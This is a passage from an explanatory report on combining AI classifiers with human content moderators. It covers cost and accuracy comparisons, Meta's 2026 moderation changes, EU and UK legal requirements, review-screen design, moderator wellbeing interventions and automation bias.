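| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

The reviewers cost about 65 cents per video and Flash-Lite less than 2 cents. Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the relevant videos than the reviewers did but raised many more false alarms. GPT-4o instead missed many relevant videos, finding only 64% of those about death, injury and conflict.

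The comparison is probably biased in the reviewers' favour, because a senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their decisions, and the final labels also came from this review process. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The task was also simpler than most moderation, because whether a video features alcohol is largely a question of fact, while many platform rules depend on intent and context.

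Levi and colleagues suggest having a model filter the videos first and people check the ones it flags. With the error rates in the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash would send about 960 of the 1,500 videos to reviewers, and the total cost would fall from $974 to about $680. The saving is modest because more than half of the videos were relevant. If only 1% were, the model would send about 23% of them to reviewers, and the total cost would be about $285. But only about 4% of those sent would be relevant, so the platform could not safely let the model make the final decision.

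Reviewers see only what the model flags, so they don't see anything it misses. Adding more models only partly solves this, as TikTok's researchers also concluded. All six models classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, apparently because of the word "addiction". But all six correctly classified a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, under death and injury, which one human reviewer failed to do. A person and a model may therefore check each other better than two models would.

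### Letting people define where the model may decide

Lai and colleagues proposed conditional delegation as an alternative to routing by confidence. Before a platform uses a model, people examine its decisions and define the kinds of posts on which they trust it. The model can act only on those posts. The platform can send the others to a moderator or another model, or leave them alone.

The researchers tested the idea with keywords. A participant searched for a word, looked at how the model had classified comments containing it, and decided whether to add the word as a rule. The model could then report a comment only if it contained one of the chosen words and the model had classified it as toxic. This differs from the ordinary keyword rules that many Reddit moderators use, which report every comment containing a listed word.

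On Wikipedia, the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word "you". The word therefore worked well as a condition for trusting the model, even though a rule that reported every comment containing it would be useless.

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 people through an online job marketplace and excluded six who did poorly on a preliminary test. Some participants wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and others wrote them for Reddit comments, which did not. Within each group, some wrote ordinary keyword rules without seeing the model's decisions.

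On both sites, delegation rules gave higher precision than the model alone. They also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. Showing participants the words that most often influenced the model made the Reddit results worse. The list included a common swear word, which participants who saw the model's decisions were more likely to choose. On Wikipedia the word signalled an attack, but it often appeared in harmless Reddit comments.

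The participants were not professional moderators, and the study measured precision and the number of comments caught, not the share of all toxic comments that the rules missed. The study suggests that people can find areas where a fairly good model is reliable, but their rules cannot fully make up for a model that is poorly suited to its material. The researchers had already seen this problem when they used a version of their model to report comments in a Reddit community, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

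For new variants, the main advantage of trusting a detector only on certain types of post is that a low score alone no longer clears a post. Suppose a platform trusts its scam detector on posts that promise investment returns but not on stories about inheritances. If a user reports an ad about a will, it goes to a moderator even if the detector gives it a low score, such as 0.22. The platform could not review every post outside the trusted types, since that would include recipes and holiday photos, but it could review those that users report or that spread unusually fast. People also have to revise which types are trusted as scams change, because a new trick can appear in a type of post that the detector used to handle well.

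### The dispute over Meta's 2026 changes

Meta has gone further in replacing people. In March 2026 it announced "more advanced AI systems" to moderate its apps. The Financial Times reported in June that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people. The figure came from people familiar with the plans, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which added that appeals usually still went to human reviewers. Meta aimed to replace more than 90% of review work for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

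In November, several Meta employees told the Guardian that mass layoffs had accompanied the change. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees also said that the AI systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. One employee had tried to report problems to particular teams but found that those teams no longer existed.

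Meta disputed this account. It told the Guardian that the new systems "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" on average when enforcing against violating content (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta also said that the systems found 10% more actual violations and that users could appeal.

The statement gives no error rates, sample sizes or results by language, and it does not define a mistake, so Meta's average and the employees' account could both be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes per 1,000 decisions in every language. If the AI makes 70 per 1,000 in English and 155 in other languages, and 80% of decisions concern English posts, it averages 87 per 1,000. It would then make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall but 55% more outside English.

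The total number of mistakes could also rise while the error rate falls. If the AI made five times as many decisions as the people it replaced, an error rate 13% lower would still produce more than four times as many mistakes.

The employees' complaints are harder to weigh because they are anonymous and do not include error rates. Employees can notice failures that a company's tests miss, but those whose colleagues have lost their jobs may notice failures more readily than improvements.

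Neither account shows how well the new systems handle new variants. To count mistakes, Meta needs test posts for which it already knows the right answer, and those posts probably include few violations that its policy does not describe. For new variants, the loss of specialist teams could matter more than the average error rate, because a reviewer who notices a gap in the policy needs somebody with the time and authority to change it.

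### What the law requires

The Digital Services Act mainly requires human involvement after a user complains about a moderation decision. It does not require a person to look at a post before a platform removes it. Article 20, the subject of Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), requires platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions and to have appropriately qualified staff supervise the outcomes. Platforms cannot decide these complaints solely by automated means. Most small companies are exempt.

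An uploader can complain about a removal, and somebody who reported illegal content can complain if the platform left it up. Reporters' complaints are more useful for finding new variants because the posts are still online, but they depend on reporters knowing they have the right to complain and persisting after the first refusal.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may also apply. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. Removing one comment would rarely qualify, but closing an account that somebody relies on for a living might. If the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

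These rules may still apply when a person nominally makes the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the German credit agency SCHUFA can be making an automated decision just by producing a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The case did not concern moderation, but a similar argument could apply if moderators almost always follow a machine suggestion.

In the UK, Ofcom's codes of practice on illegal content have applied since March 2025. They recommend ways for companies to meet their duties under the Online Safety Act, but companies can use other methods that are equally effective. Under the codes, platforms can use people, software or both for most moderation. Large or higher-risk services should have enough moderation resources and train their moderators. When software matches hashes of known child sexual abuse material, human moderators should review an appropriate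 proportion of the content it detects, but the codes do not set a percentage.

None of these rules guarantees that a person will see a new variant that software has cleared. The EU's safeguards mainly help people who know about a decision and want to challenge it, and the UK's rule on hash matching concerns copies of known images.

### When a person's involvement is meaningful

A platform can include a person in every decision without giving that person any real influence. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people only rubber-stamp a machine's decisions, and discusses social media moderation as one example. European data protection authorities apply a similar test under the GDPR, in which the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

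The purpose of human review also matters. Vargas Penagos discusses work by the legal scholars Griffin and Stallman, who argue that human review under the Digital Services Act should mainly improve the system and give users reasons they can understand. They are sceptical of adding people merely to have someone to hold accountable, since the law already makes platforms responsible. By this standard, when a reviewer overturns a wrongful removal, the platform should also use the decision to correct the detector or policy that caused the mistake.

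Mahlow takes a broader view than the law, which focuses on individual complaints. The review's 14 factors can be used to judge both existing and planned arrangements, and Mahlow treats human expertise as important in designing and training the software as well as in deciding cases. In *Better Together*, Stenzel and Kettemann (2026) also criticise narrow human-in-the-loop approaches and argue that the Digital Services Act overlooks how people and software affect each other's decisions. For example, a moderator may accept a wrong label because of automation bias, and the platform may then train the next version of the software on that decision.

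Working conditions also affect the result. Chen and colleagues point out that automating the confident cases reduces people's exposure to distressing videos. But if software takes all the easy cases, harder ones may fill a larger part of each shift, and a schedule based on the time people needed for easy cases would leave too little time for them. According to HIIG, large platforms often outsource this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where moderators review disturbing material under precarious conditions.

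Moderators also need a way to report that the policy does not fit. If the only buttons are "scam" and "no violation", a careful moderator will clear the ad about the will. A third option, such as "harmful but not covered", would send the ad to the policy team and keep it out of the training data until the team decides.

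## Presenting a flagged item to the moderator

A "harmful but not covered" button helps only if the moderator notices that the policy does not cover the post, which depends partly on what else is on the screen. A platform can show the post alone or with machine suggestions, some of which are much easier to check than others.

### What a screen can show

The simplest screen shows only the post, so the moderator has to compare it with the policy from memory. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, note that policy handbooks typically contain hundreds of detailed rules. Moderators can also miss violations when the screen omits part of the post. For example, they cannot find a scam that begins on a linked page if the screen doesn't show that page.

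A label such as "investment scam" narrows the moderator's search to a few rules. If the label is wrong, the moderator will start with the wrong rules, and they can check the label only by reviewing the whole post.

A score shows how confident the software is, but a moderator cannot verify it from a single post. For a new variant, a low score is weak evidence that the post is harmless.

If the screen quotes the rule, the moderator can compare its wording with the post and notice any gap in the rule. For example, a moderator who sees the ad about the celebrity's will beside the definition of an investment scam can tell that the ad does not meet it.

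Highlighting shows the moderator which words or seconds of video led to the flag, so they can quickly check whether that part supports the label. In a news report, for example, "guaranteed profits" may be a quotation from the scammers. But the moderator may look only at the highlighted part and miss a violation elsewhere.

The screen can also show similar past cases and how moderators decided them. These are useful when the moderator can see what differs, for example between the banker clip and a news report that warns about it. A past decision may have been wrong, or the policy may have changed since.

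A written reason connects the evidence to a rule. The hints in *ComplLLM* (2026), a system for supporting human decisions, name a pattern such as "promotes violence", quote a short excerpt and explain the pattern in one sentence. The moderator can check each part separately. But a convincing reason may not be why the item was flagged. In *MoMoE* (2025), several models produce a decision and a language model then writes an explanation of it. A moderator can judge whether the explanation is sound, but not whether it describes how the models reached their decision.

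### Google's hints for long videos

Two studies measured how suggestions like these affect working moderators. The earlier one, by Deodhar and colleagues at Google, dealt with videos too long to watch in full in the time available. Moderators had to mark where each violation occurred and which detailed rule it broke. They chose which parts to watch, so they could miss a brief violation.

The researchers trained a model on passages that moderators had already marked. It split each video into short, overlapping windows and scored the pictures and sound in each one against each rule. The first version of the tool drew the scores as line graphs along the video's timeline, and moderators could jump to the peaks. The graphs covered only seven rules to avoid cluttering the screen.

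The second version marked proposed segments on the timeline. For each rule, the software used the threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision at 40% or more. It merged nearby segments, ranked them by score and seriousness, and showed only the top few. Moderators could accept or reject each segment. With this design, the hints covered 18 rules.

To test the tool, the researchers used the decisions of 150 experienced quality reviewers as the standard. These experts had no fixed productivity targets, so they could spend longer on each video. One expert and two moderators from a pool of 400 generalists reviewed each video independently. A generalist's decision counted as correct if it matched the expert's.

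The study reports only relative changes in precision and recall:

| Videos tested | Comparison | Precision | Recall | Number of videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of all traffic | Graphs against no hints | +9.8% | +1.4% | 3,456 |
| Sample of all traffic | Graphs and segments against graphs alone | +10.0% | +5.6% | 2,914 |
| Only videos with hints | Graphs against no hints | +4.2% | +3.6% | 3,319 |
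| Only videos with hints | Graphs and segments against graphs alone | +7.0% | +14.3% | 682 |

If precision and recall had both started at 50%, the two improvements on all traffic would have raised precision to about 60% and recall to about 54%.

The recall figures are less certain than the number of videos suggests, because recall depends only on the videos that break a rule. Between 13% and 20% of the videos with hints broke a rule, so the 14.3% gain was measured on roughly 90 to 140 videos. The study gives no margins of error and doesn't make clear whether the experts saw the hints. If they did, some of the improvement could come from experts and generalists following the same suggestions.

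The results also cannot show how much of the second improvement came from replacing graphs with segments, because the number of rules covered more than doubled at the same time. For violence, coverage went from two rules to nine and recall rose by 35%, so the additional rules probably explain much of the gain.

The graphs reduced review time for violating videos by 14% if the video was longer than 10 minutes and by 20% if it was longer than 30. Adding segments increased review time by 3% compared with the graphs alone, but moderators marked 24% more segments per video. The extra time may be worthwhile for a platform that has to tell uploaders exactly what was wrong.

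Moderators accepted 35% of the segments the software proposed. Because the software aimed for a precision of 40%, Deodhar and colleagues take this as a sign that moderators checked the segments. The similar percentages are reassuring but don't prove that moderators accepted the right ones. If 40 of 100 proposed segments were correct, a moderator could accept 35 by choosing 22 correct segments and 13 wrong ones.

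Of the segments moderators submitted, 56% did not overlap with any hint, which is better evidence that they kept looking for themselves. Their own searching matters for new variants because the model can propose segments only for rules it has learned. The figure doesn't show how many violations moderators missed outside the hints.

### Snap's highlighted words

Short posts leave much less time to save. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations could speed up 25 professional moderators at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English text posts, 800 on each of three screens:

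- The first showed only the post.
- The second added the rule that the post had supposedly broken.
- The third highlighted words in the post and labelled their role, for example as the target of an attack or as a dehumanising comparison.

The researchers varied the order of the screens and rotated the posts between them, so no moderator saw the same post twice. They told moderators to judge the post and not the explanation.

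Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post without an explanation. Quoting the rule made no measurable difference (0.02 seconds). Highlighting reduced the average by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. With highlighting, a moderator could review about 1,286 posts in six productive hours instead of 1,191.

The effect varied widely around the average. Highlighting made nine of the 25 moderators significantly faster and three slower, and made no clear difference for the other 13. All three who slowed down had started with the highlighted screen. They may have needed time to get used to the posts, which nearly half of the moderators described as different from their usual work.

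Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation. With the post alone, individual moderators scored between 73% and 92%. These scores should be read with some caution because the correct answers came from crowdworkers' labels, whereas platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as the standard.

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the highlighted screen. Most (60%) said they had used the highlights consistently, compared with 8% for the quoted rules. Another 80% had read the quoted rules only when in doubt, which is understandable because experienced moderators already know the rules. Since the posts broke rules the moderators knew, the study provides little evidence about whether a quoted rule helps with an unfamiliar post.

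The researchers took human-made highlights from an existing dataset because the best available model had an F1 of only 53% at producing such explanations. They then added errors on purpose. In each set of 800 posts, 80% were hateful with a correct explanation, 10% were hateful with a wrong one, and 10% were harmless but presented as violations. The researchers edited the wrong explanations by hand to make them plausible, because they feared that obvious mistakes would lead moderators to ignore all the explanations.

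The saving of 1.34 seconds therefore applies to explanations that are right four times out of five. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a better model alone would not reproduce the study's conditions, because 90% of the posts in the study broke a rule. In the earlier example of a platform with 10 million posts a day, only 7.4% of the flags at the lower threshold were violations. Even if the software explained every violation perfectly, it would still highlight supposed evidence against a harmless post in more than nine in ten flags. Moderators would have to spend time rejecting that evidence, and the saving could disappear.

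New variants are harder still, because the highlights used categories from an existing policy and a new variant may fit none of them. The moderators said that when they were unsure in their regular work, it was usually because of slang, unknown words or symbols, or missing cultural context. A highlight can mark an unfamiliar phrase without explaining what it means. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that adding a written explanation might make decisions on complex posts more accurate, though not faster.

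More recent experiments have mostly involved people who are not professional moderators. For example, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* studied users reporting illegal content, including cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. The best measurements of professionals' speed therefore come from 2022 and 2024, before platforms had today's language models to write the hints.

### Why flagging concentrates distressing material

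Flagging makes moderators more efficient by putting more violations in their queue. In the example with 10 million posts a day, a moderator who completed 540 reviews a shift would see about one violation every two days if posts were selected at random. The moderator would see about 40 per shift at the lower threshold and about 200 at the higher one. If the rule concerns torture or child abuse, better precision exposes moderators to more disturbing material per hour.

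The effects seem to build up over time. For *Awe Versus Aww*, over 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts. The longer they had worked as moderators, the more negative they found the experience. Pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks did little to offset this.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead tested a tool meant to make hateful text less upsetting by altering it before a moderator reads it. The tool hides the name of the targeted group and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. In one example, a comment blames women for Korea's "downfall". The tool hides "women" and changes "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". The moderator can click on either to see the original.

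The researchers divided 80 people into four equal groups. Only 11 had ever worked as moderators, mainly of online communities. Everyone judged the same 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. The control group saw the original text with targets and offensive expressions marked, as on Snap's third screen. The other groups saw the comments with targets hidden, wording softened, or both with the option of revealing the original.

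| | Original, with highlights | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, original on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Recall | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Average time for 100 comments | 18.1 min | 18.1 min | 26.1 min | 25.2 min |
| Average severity rating of hateful comments (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |

People who saw altered comments rated them as less hateful, but they did not feel better afterwards. On a scale of emotional balance from −24 to 24, the control group's score fell from 12.0 to about 2.0 during the task. The score of the group with the complete tool fell from about 10.4 to −0.3, a similar drop. Fatigue rose in every group, with no significant difference between them.

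The differences in accuracy and recall were also too small to rule out chance. Softening the wording added a significant seven or eight minutes, apparently because people tried to work out what the writer had really said. This may also explain why their mood did not improve, since they spent longer with each hateful comment and had to imagine the original. Even so, three-quarters of the people who saw only softened wording believed that it had protected their well-being.

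Softening can also hide evidence. Participants who could not reveal the original text later reviewed their decisions and wanted to delete some comments they had kept. Many of these contained slurs that the tool had covered or replaced with neutral names. For a new variant, the exact wording may be the only clue that something has changed. In the experiment, offensive expressions were already labelled in the dataset, but a real tool would have to recognise them before it could soften them, so a new slur would probably reach the moderator unaltered.

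### Blurring and greyscale

Blurring an image also protects moderators but can hide the evidence they need to judge it. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), crowdworkers sorted images into categories such as "graphic content" and "safe". A medium blur that workers could not remove lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by about 27.

Workers who could reveal part of a strongly blurred image by moving the mouse over it were as accurate and as fast as those who saw clear images. Only 18% of them expected such work to leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw clear images. The figure was 51% among workers who had to click to reveal each part, so small design details may matter. But each worker judged only nine images, and the percentages reflect how workers expected such a job to feel, not the effects of doing it.

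Other studies found some emotional benefit. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring reduced negative feelings by about 26% but made images much harder to interpret. For video, *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* reports that applying a cartoon filter and inserting pleasant videos between those under review each significantly reduced moderators' negative emotions.

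Google's moderators disliked blurring when Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested it on live review queues in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*. Moderators worked with ordinary images for two weeks, then with altered ones for another two. Positive feelings rose among the 76 moderators given greyscale images and fell among another 37 given blurred images, who found the blurring frustrating. Negative feelings did not change in either group. No group kept the ordinary images throughout, so the results could also reflect something else that changed between the two periods, or moderators' expectation that greyscale would help.

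The most recent experiments found no benefit from greyscale or a fixed blur. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in colour, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories of the images.

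A second experiment let 365 people choose a format, as moderators at Facebook can. Seventy percent chose the unaltered images, often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blur or greyscale did no better on the same measures and found their unwanted memories more distressing, possibly because they were already more sensitive to such images. About half of those who chose blur said it had made the task less upsetting, although the measurements showed no such effect.

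People in both experiments reported trying hard to imagine the details behind the blur, much as readers of the softened comments guessed at the original words. But few participants had moderated before, the task was short, and they could not remove the blur from individual images. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a fixed blur than against one that a moderator can remove.

Altered images did not seem to reduce accuracy in these experiments. However, the researchers compared accuracy on the 14 clearest violations after excluding anyone who had misjudged more than three of them, which would have hidden any large effect.

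A removable blur is still a reasonable option, since it did not slow workers down or make them less accurate, but it should not replace limits on exposure. Park and colleagues cite a standard recommendation of a 7.5-minute break after every 50 minutes of review. Matching can also spare moderators from seeing identical copies of a violent video they have already judged.

### A review screen for the ad about the will

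Suppose several users report the ad about the celebrity's will, and it reaches a moderator despite its score of 0.22. The table shows what the moderator's screen might look like, with invented details.

| Part of the screen | What appears | What the moderator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Whole item | The ad, its caption, the advertiser's name and a saved copy of the linked page | Whether the ad is harmless once the page behind it is visible |
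| Source of the flag | "9 user reports; score 0.22; few similar posts in training data" | Whether the low score is a reason to clear the ad |
| Highlighted evidence | "Read what the will revealed" in the ad; "Deposit $250 to begin" on the page | Whether the two passages belong to the same deception |
| Similar past case | The banker clip, removed as a scam, with its linked page | Whether the sign-up forms match although the stories differ |
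| Quoted rule | The definition of an investment scam | Whether the ad promises high returns or contains a fake endorsement |
| Written reason | "The ad leads to a request for money. It does not meet the current definition." | Whether both statements are true |
| Decision | "Scam", "No violation" or "Harmful but not covered", with space for a note | |

The highlights are visible from the start because Snap's moderators used them and worked faster with them. They mark passages in both the ad and the linked page so that the moderator does not judge the ad from one phrase. For familiar violations, the platform could hide the quoted rule behind a button, since showing it saved experienced moderators no time. Here the rule stays visible because the moderator needs to notice the mismatch between it and the ad.

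The note about training data is meant to keep the moderator from taking "0.22" as evidence that the ad is safe. The ad doesn't need to be blurred, but in a queue for graphic violence, the same screen could start with a blurred image that clears when the moderator hovers over it.

No experiment has tested this combination, and it would take longer to read than the post alone. If the average review took 60 seconds instead of 40, a moderator would complete 360 reviews a shift instead of 540. The platform could therefore show the full screen only for reported or unfamiliar posts. The two matching images, the caption and the link would usually be enough to judge a cropped copy of the banker clip.

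## What moderators do when the machine is wrong or silent

The screen for the ad about the celebrity's will helps only if the moderator disagrees with the software when it is wrong, and people often don't. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or its silence despite contrary evidence, can lead to two kinds of error.

A moderator may accept a wrong suggestion, such as when the software labels a news report about the banker clip as an "investment scam" and the moderator removes the report. A moderator may also miss something the software did not mark. For example, the software highlights a swear word in the second minute of a long video. The moderator decides it is acceptable and overlooks a sales pitch for the sham trading platform in the ninth minute.

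The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors from settings such as aviation. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), names no psychological bias other than automation bias.

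### When advice makes a moderator less accurate

Suppose a moderator working alone judges 85% of posts correctly. With software that suggests "violation" or "no violation", the moderator follows 97% of correct suggestions and overrides 40% of wrong ones. Since there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong suggestion always gives the right one. The moderator's accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r

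Here a is the share of suggestions that are correct, f is the share of correct suggestions that the moderator follows, and r is the share of wrong suggestions that the moderator overrides.

| Accuracy of the software | Correct suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions overridden | Moderator's accuracy with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.3% of posts | 4.0% of posts | 91.3% |
| 79% | 76.6% of posts | 8.4% of posts | 85.0% |
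| 60% | 58.2% of posts | 16.0% of posts | 74.2% |
| 0% | 0% of posts | 40.0% of posts | 40.0% |

On familiar posts, where the software is 90% accurate, the moderator does better with it than alone. If its accuracy drops to 60% on a new variant, the moderator does better alone. The break-even point is about 79% accuracy.

The last row is plausible because a detector that has never learned a type of scam can be wrong about every example. Suppose a queue contains 980 familiar posts and 20 ads like the one about the will, and the software labels all 20 ads "no violation". Alone, the moderator would judge 850 of the 1,000 posts correctly, including 17 of the ads. With the software, the moderator would judge about 903 correctly, including only eight of the ads. A manager who looks only at overall accuracy would see an improvement of about five percentage points and miss the decline on the ads.

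A moderator who follows a policy with a gap in it would probably get far fewer of the ads right without software than the 17 in the example, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy by as much.

One check on whether the assumed rates are realistic comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which measured them on two kinds of multiple-choice question. A group of 100 people solved visual puzzles, some of them without AI, and 80 others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI answered six out of ten correctly. "Recovery" in the table means that a participant rejected a wrong answer and picked the right one.

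| Task | What participants saw with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
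| Logic questions | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Even in the best condition, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes. Some of these failures came from the difficulty of the puzzles rather than automation bias. People without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many participants could not have found the right answer even if they had distrusted the AI.

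Explanations from a language model had the highest recovery rate on the logic questions and the lowest on the puzzles, although the differences on the puzzles could be due to chance. Written explanations may have helped more with logic because a reader can check a verbal argument step by step. If so, a written reason might help a moderator more with a post whose meaning is in its words than with one that depends on a picture. This is only a plausible guess, because each condition had just 20 people.

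The assumed override rate of 40% is therefore within the measured range. The assumed 97% agreement with correct advice is higher than any rate in the table, but a moderator who is 85% accurate when working alone would already agree with most correct suggestions.

### One suggestion or arguments for several categories

Hints like those in *ComplLLM* and most labels recommend a single answer. A tool can instead show arguments for and against several answers and let the person choose. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* compares the two approaches in an experiment with 450 people in Germany, who were ordinary internet users reporting illegal content, not moderators deciding what to do with it.

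Each person saw an invented social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. To report a post, they had to choose the provision of German law that it broke, mark the relevant evidence and explain their reasons. The researchers divided them into three groups of 150:

- One group had no AI help.
- Another saw a single highlighted provision with a short rationale.
- The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

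In both groups with AI help, the AI was right about one of the two illegal posts and wrong about the other. The researchers planted three kinds of error. For a post that incited hatred against refugees, a "near-miss" error pointed to a similar offence, such as incitement to crime, an "overbroad" error to a related but wider provision, such as defamation of religion, and an "out-of-scope" error to something irrelevant, such as the law on taking private photographs.

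| | One suggestion | Arguments for several provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Chose removal or another severe action after an overbroad error | 81.5% | 91.7% |

Showing arguments for several provisions helped a lot when the AI was wrong. It did slightly worse when the AI was right, which could be due to chance, though the study was not precise enough to rule out a real loss. If both differences are real, showing several arguments works better than showing a single suggestion whenever the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. The single suggestion does slightly better when the AI is right 90% of the time (82.6% against 81.2%), but worse when it is right 60% of the time (70.4% against 78.8%).

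Near-miss errors misled people most, since an irrelevant suggestion is easy to reject. The arguments also helped most against near misses. This matters for new variants because a classifier will often put them in a neighbouring category. For example, it might label the page that collects voice recordings "investment scam", which is wrong but close enough to seem right.

The arguments did not reliably improve people's written reasons, which two trained annotators rated for completeness, depth, proportionality and overall quality across the three groups. A platform that wants moderators to explain a gap in the policy should not expect arguments on the screen to improve their notes. There was also no sign that the arguments made people less severe. The table shows an increase in severe actions, though this could be due to chance.

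Part of the advantage may come from the layout. The single suggestion was already highlighted, while people who saw several arguments had to make their own selection, so a platform might gain something just by not preselecting an answer. But when the researchers planted an error, they gave the wrong provision the stronger arguments, and people who saw several arguments still resisted it more often.

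These results are hard to apply to moderation, mainly because the test measured accuracy only on illegal posts. The researchers excluded people who had reported any of the ten harmless ones. In a real review queue, most flags can be false, so moderators need to recognise when a post breaks no rule. Professional moderators also know their rules better than these participants knew German criminal law, and they usually spend seconds on a post rather than three or four minutes.

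### Separate advice for pictures and text

Software that examines a whole post usually combines its results into one score. A platform could also show the result for each part, for example "picture: harmless; caption: suspicious". A moderator might then notice a conflict that the combined score doesn't show.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this idea with used-car listings. Their 240 participants, none of them car dealers, judged whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. A language model assessed each listing three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications (such as mileage and year), and once from both. All participants saw the assessment based on both, and half also saw the two separate assessments. Within each half, only some participants saw written explanations.

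The combined advice was right for 75% of listings both when the two separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants treated it as evidence.

| | Combined advice only | Separate assessments also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice, all listings | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice, all listings | 41.9% | 35.8% |
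| Followed correct advice when the assessments agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice when the assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Followed correct advice when the assessments conflicted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice when the assessments conflicted | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants followed the advice more often when they saw agreement, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers had expected visible conflict to serve as a warning, but it had almost no effect, perhaps because nobody had told participants what a conflict meant.

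Accuracy still rose slightly, because the advice was right three times out of four and moderators followed it more often. The most accurate group, which saw both separate assessments and explanations, judged 66.9% of listings correctly, but would have reached 75% by accepting every piece of advice. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the rate of following correct advice by 9.2 percentage points and lowered the rate of overriding wrong advice by 12.5 points. If those effects stayed the same, showing agreement would reduce accuracy once the advice was right less than about 58% of the time.

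This problem takes a different form in moderation than with used cars, because harmless parts can combine into a harmful post. For the pro-eating-disorder video of an empty bowl captioned "breakfast", separate assessments of the picture, the song and the caption would all be "harmless". A moderator who saw three matching labels could feel more confident in clearing the video than one who saw none. Mishra and colleagues suggest that platforms show separate assessments, if at all, only when the assessments conflict, and explain what the conflict means for the reliability of the advice. They have not yet tested that design.

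### Software and professionals judging the same comments

The people in these experiments were amateurs, and professional moderators may be harder to mislead. At Snap, moderators' accuracy did not change significantly when they saw explanations, even though one in five was wrong.

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares OpenWeb's software with paid moderators in the comment sections of AOL, an American news portal. The software either published a comment immediately and sent it to a moderator for checking, or held it until a moderator approved it. The comparison covers ten real comments, two in each of five categories.

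The moderators' final decisions differed from the software's initial ones on four comments. They blocked three that the software had published and published one that it had held. The four comments were the two hateful ones, one that revealed private information and one that was sexually explicit. The differences on the hateful comments fit the earlier evidence that software has difficulty with context in hate speech. The decisions matched on both personal attacks and both violent comments.

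At least in this system, moderators did not just approve whatever the software had done. But the comparison does not show how often they overrode the software's mistakes, because there was no independent standard for which decisions were right. Ten comments, chosen as typical examples of each category, are also too few to estimate a rate of disagreement.

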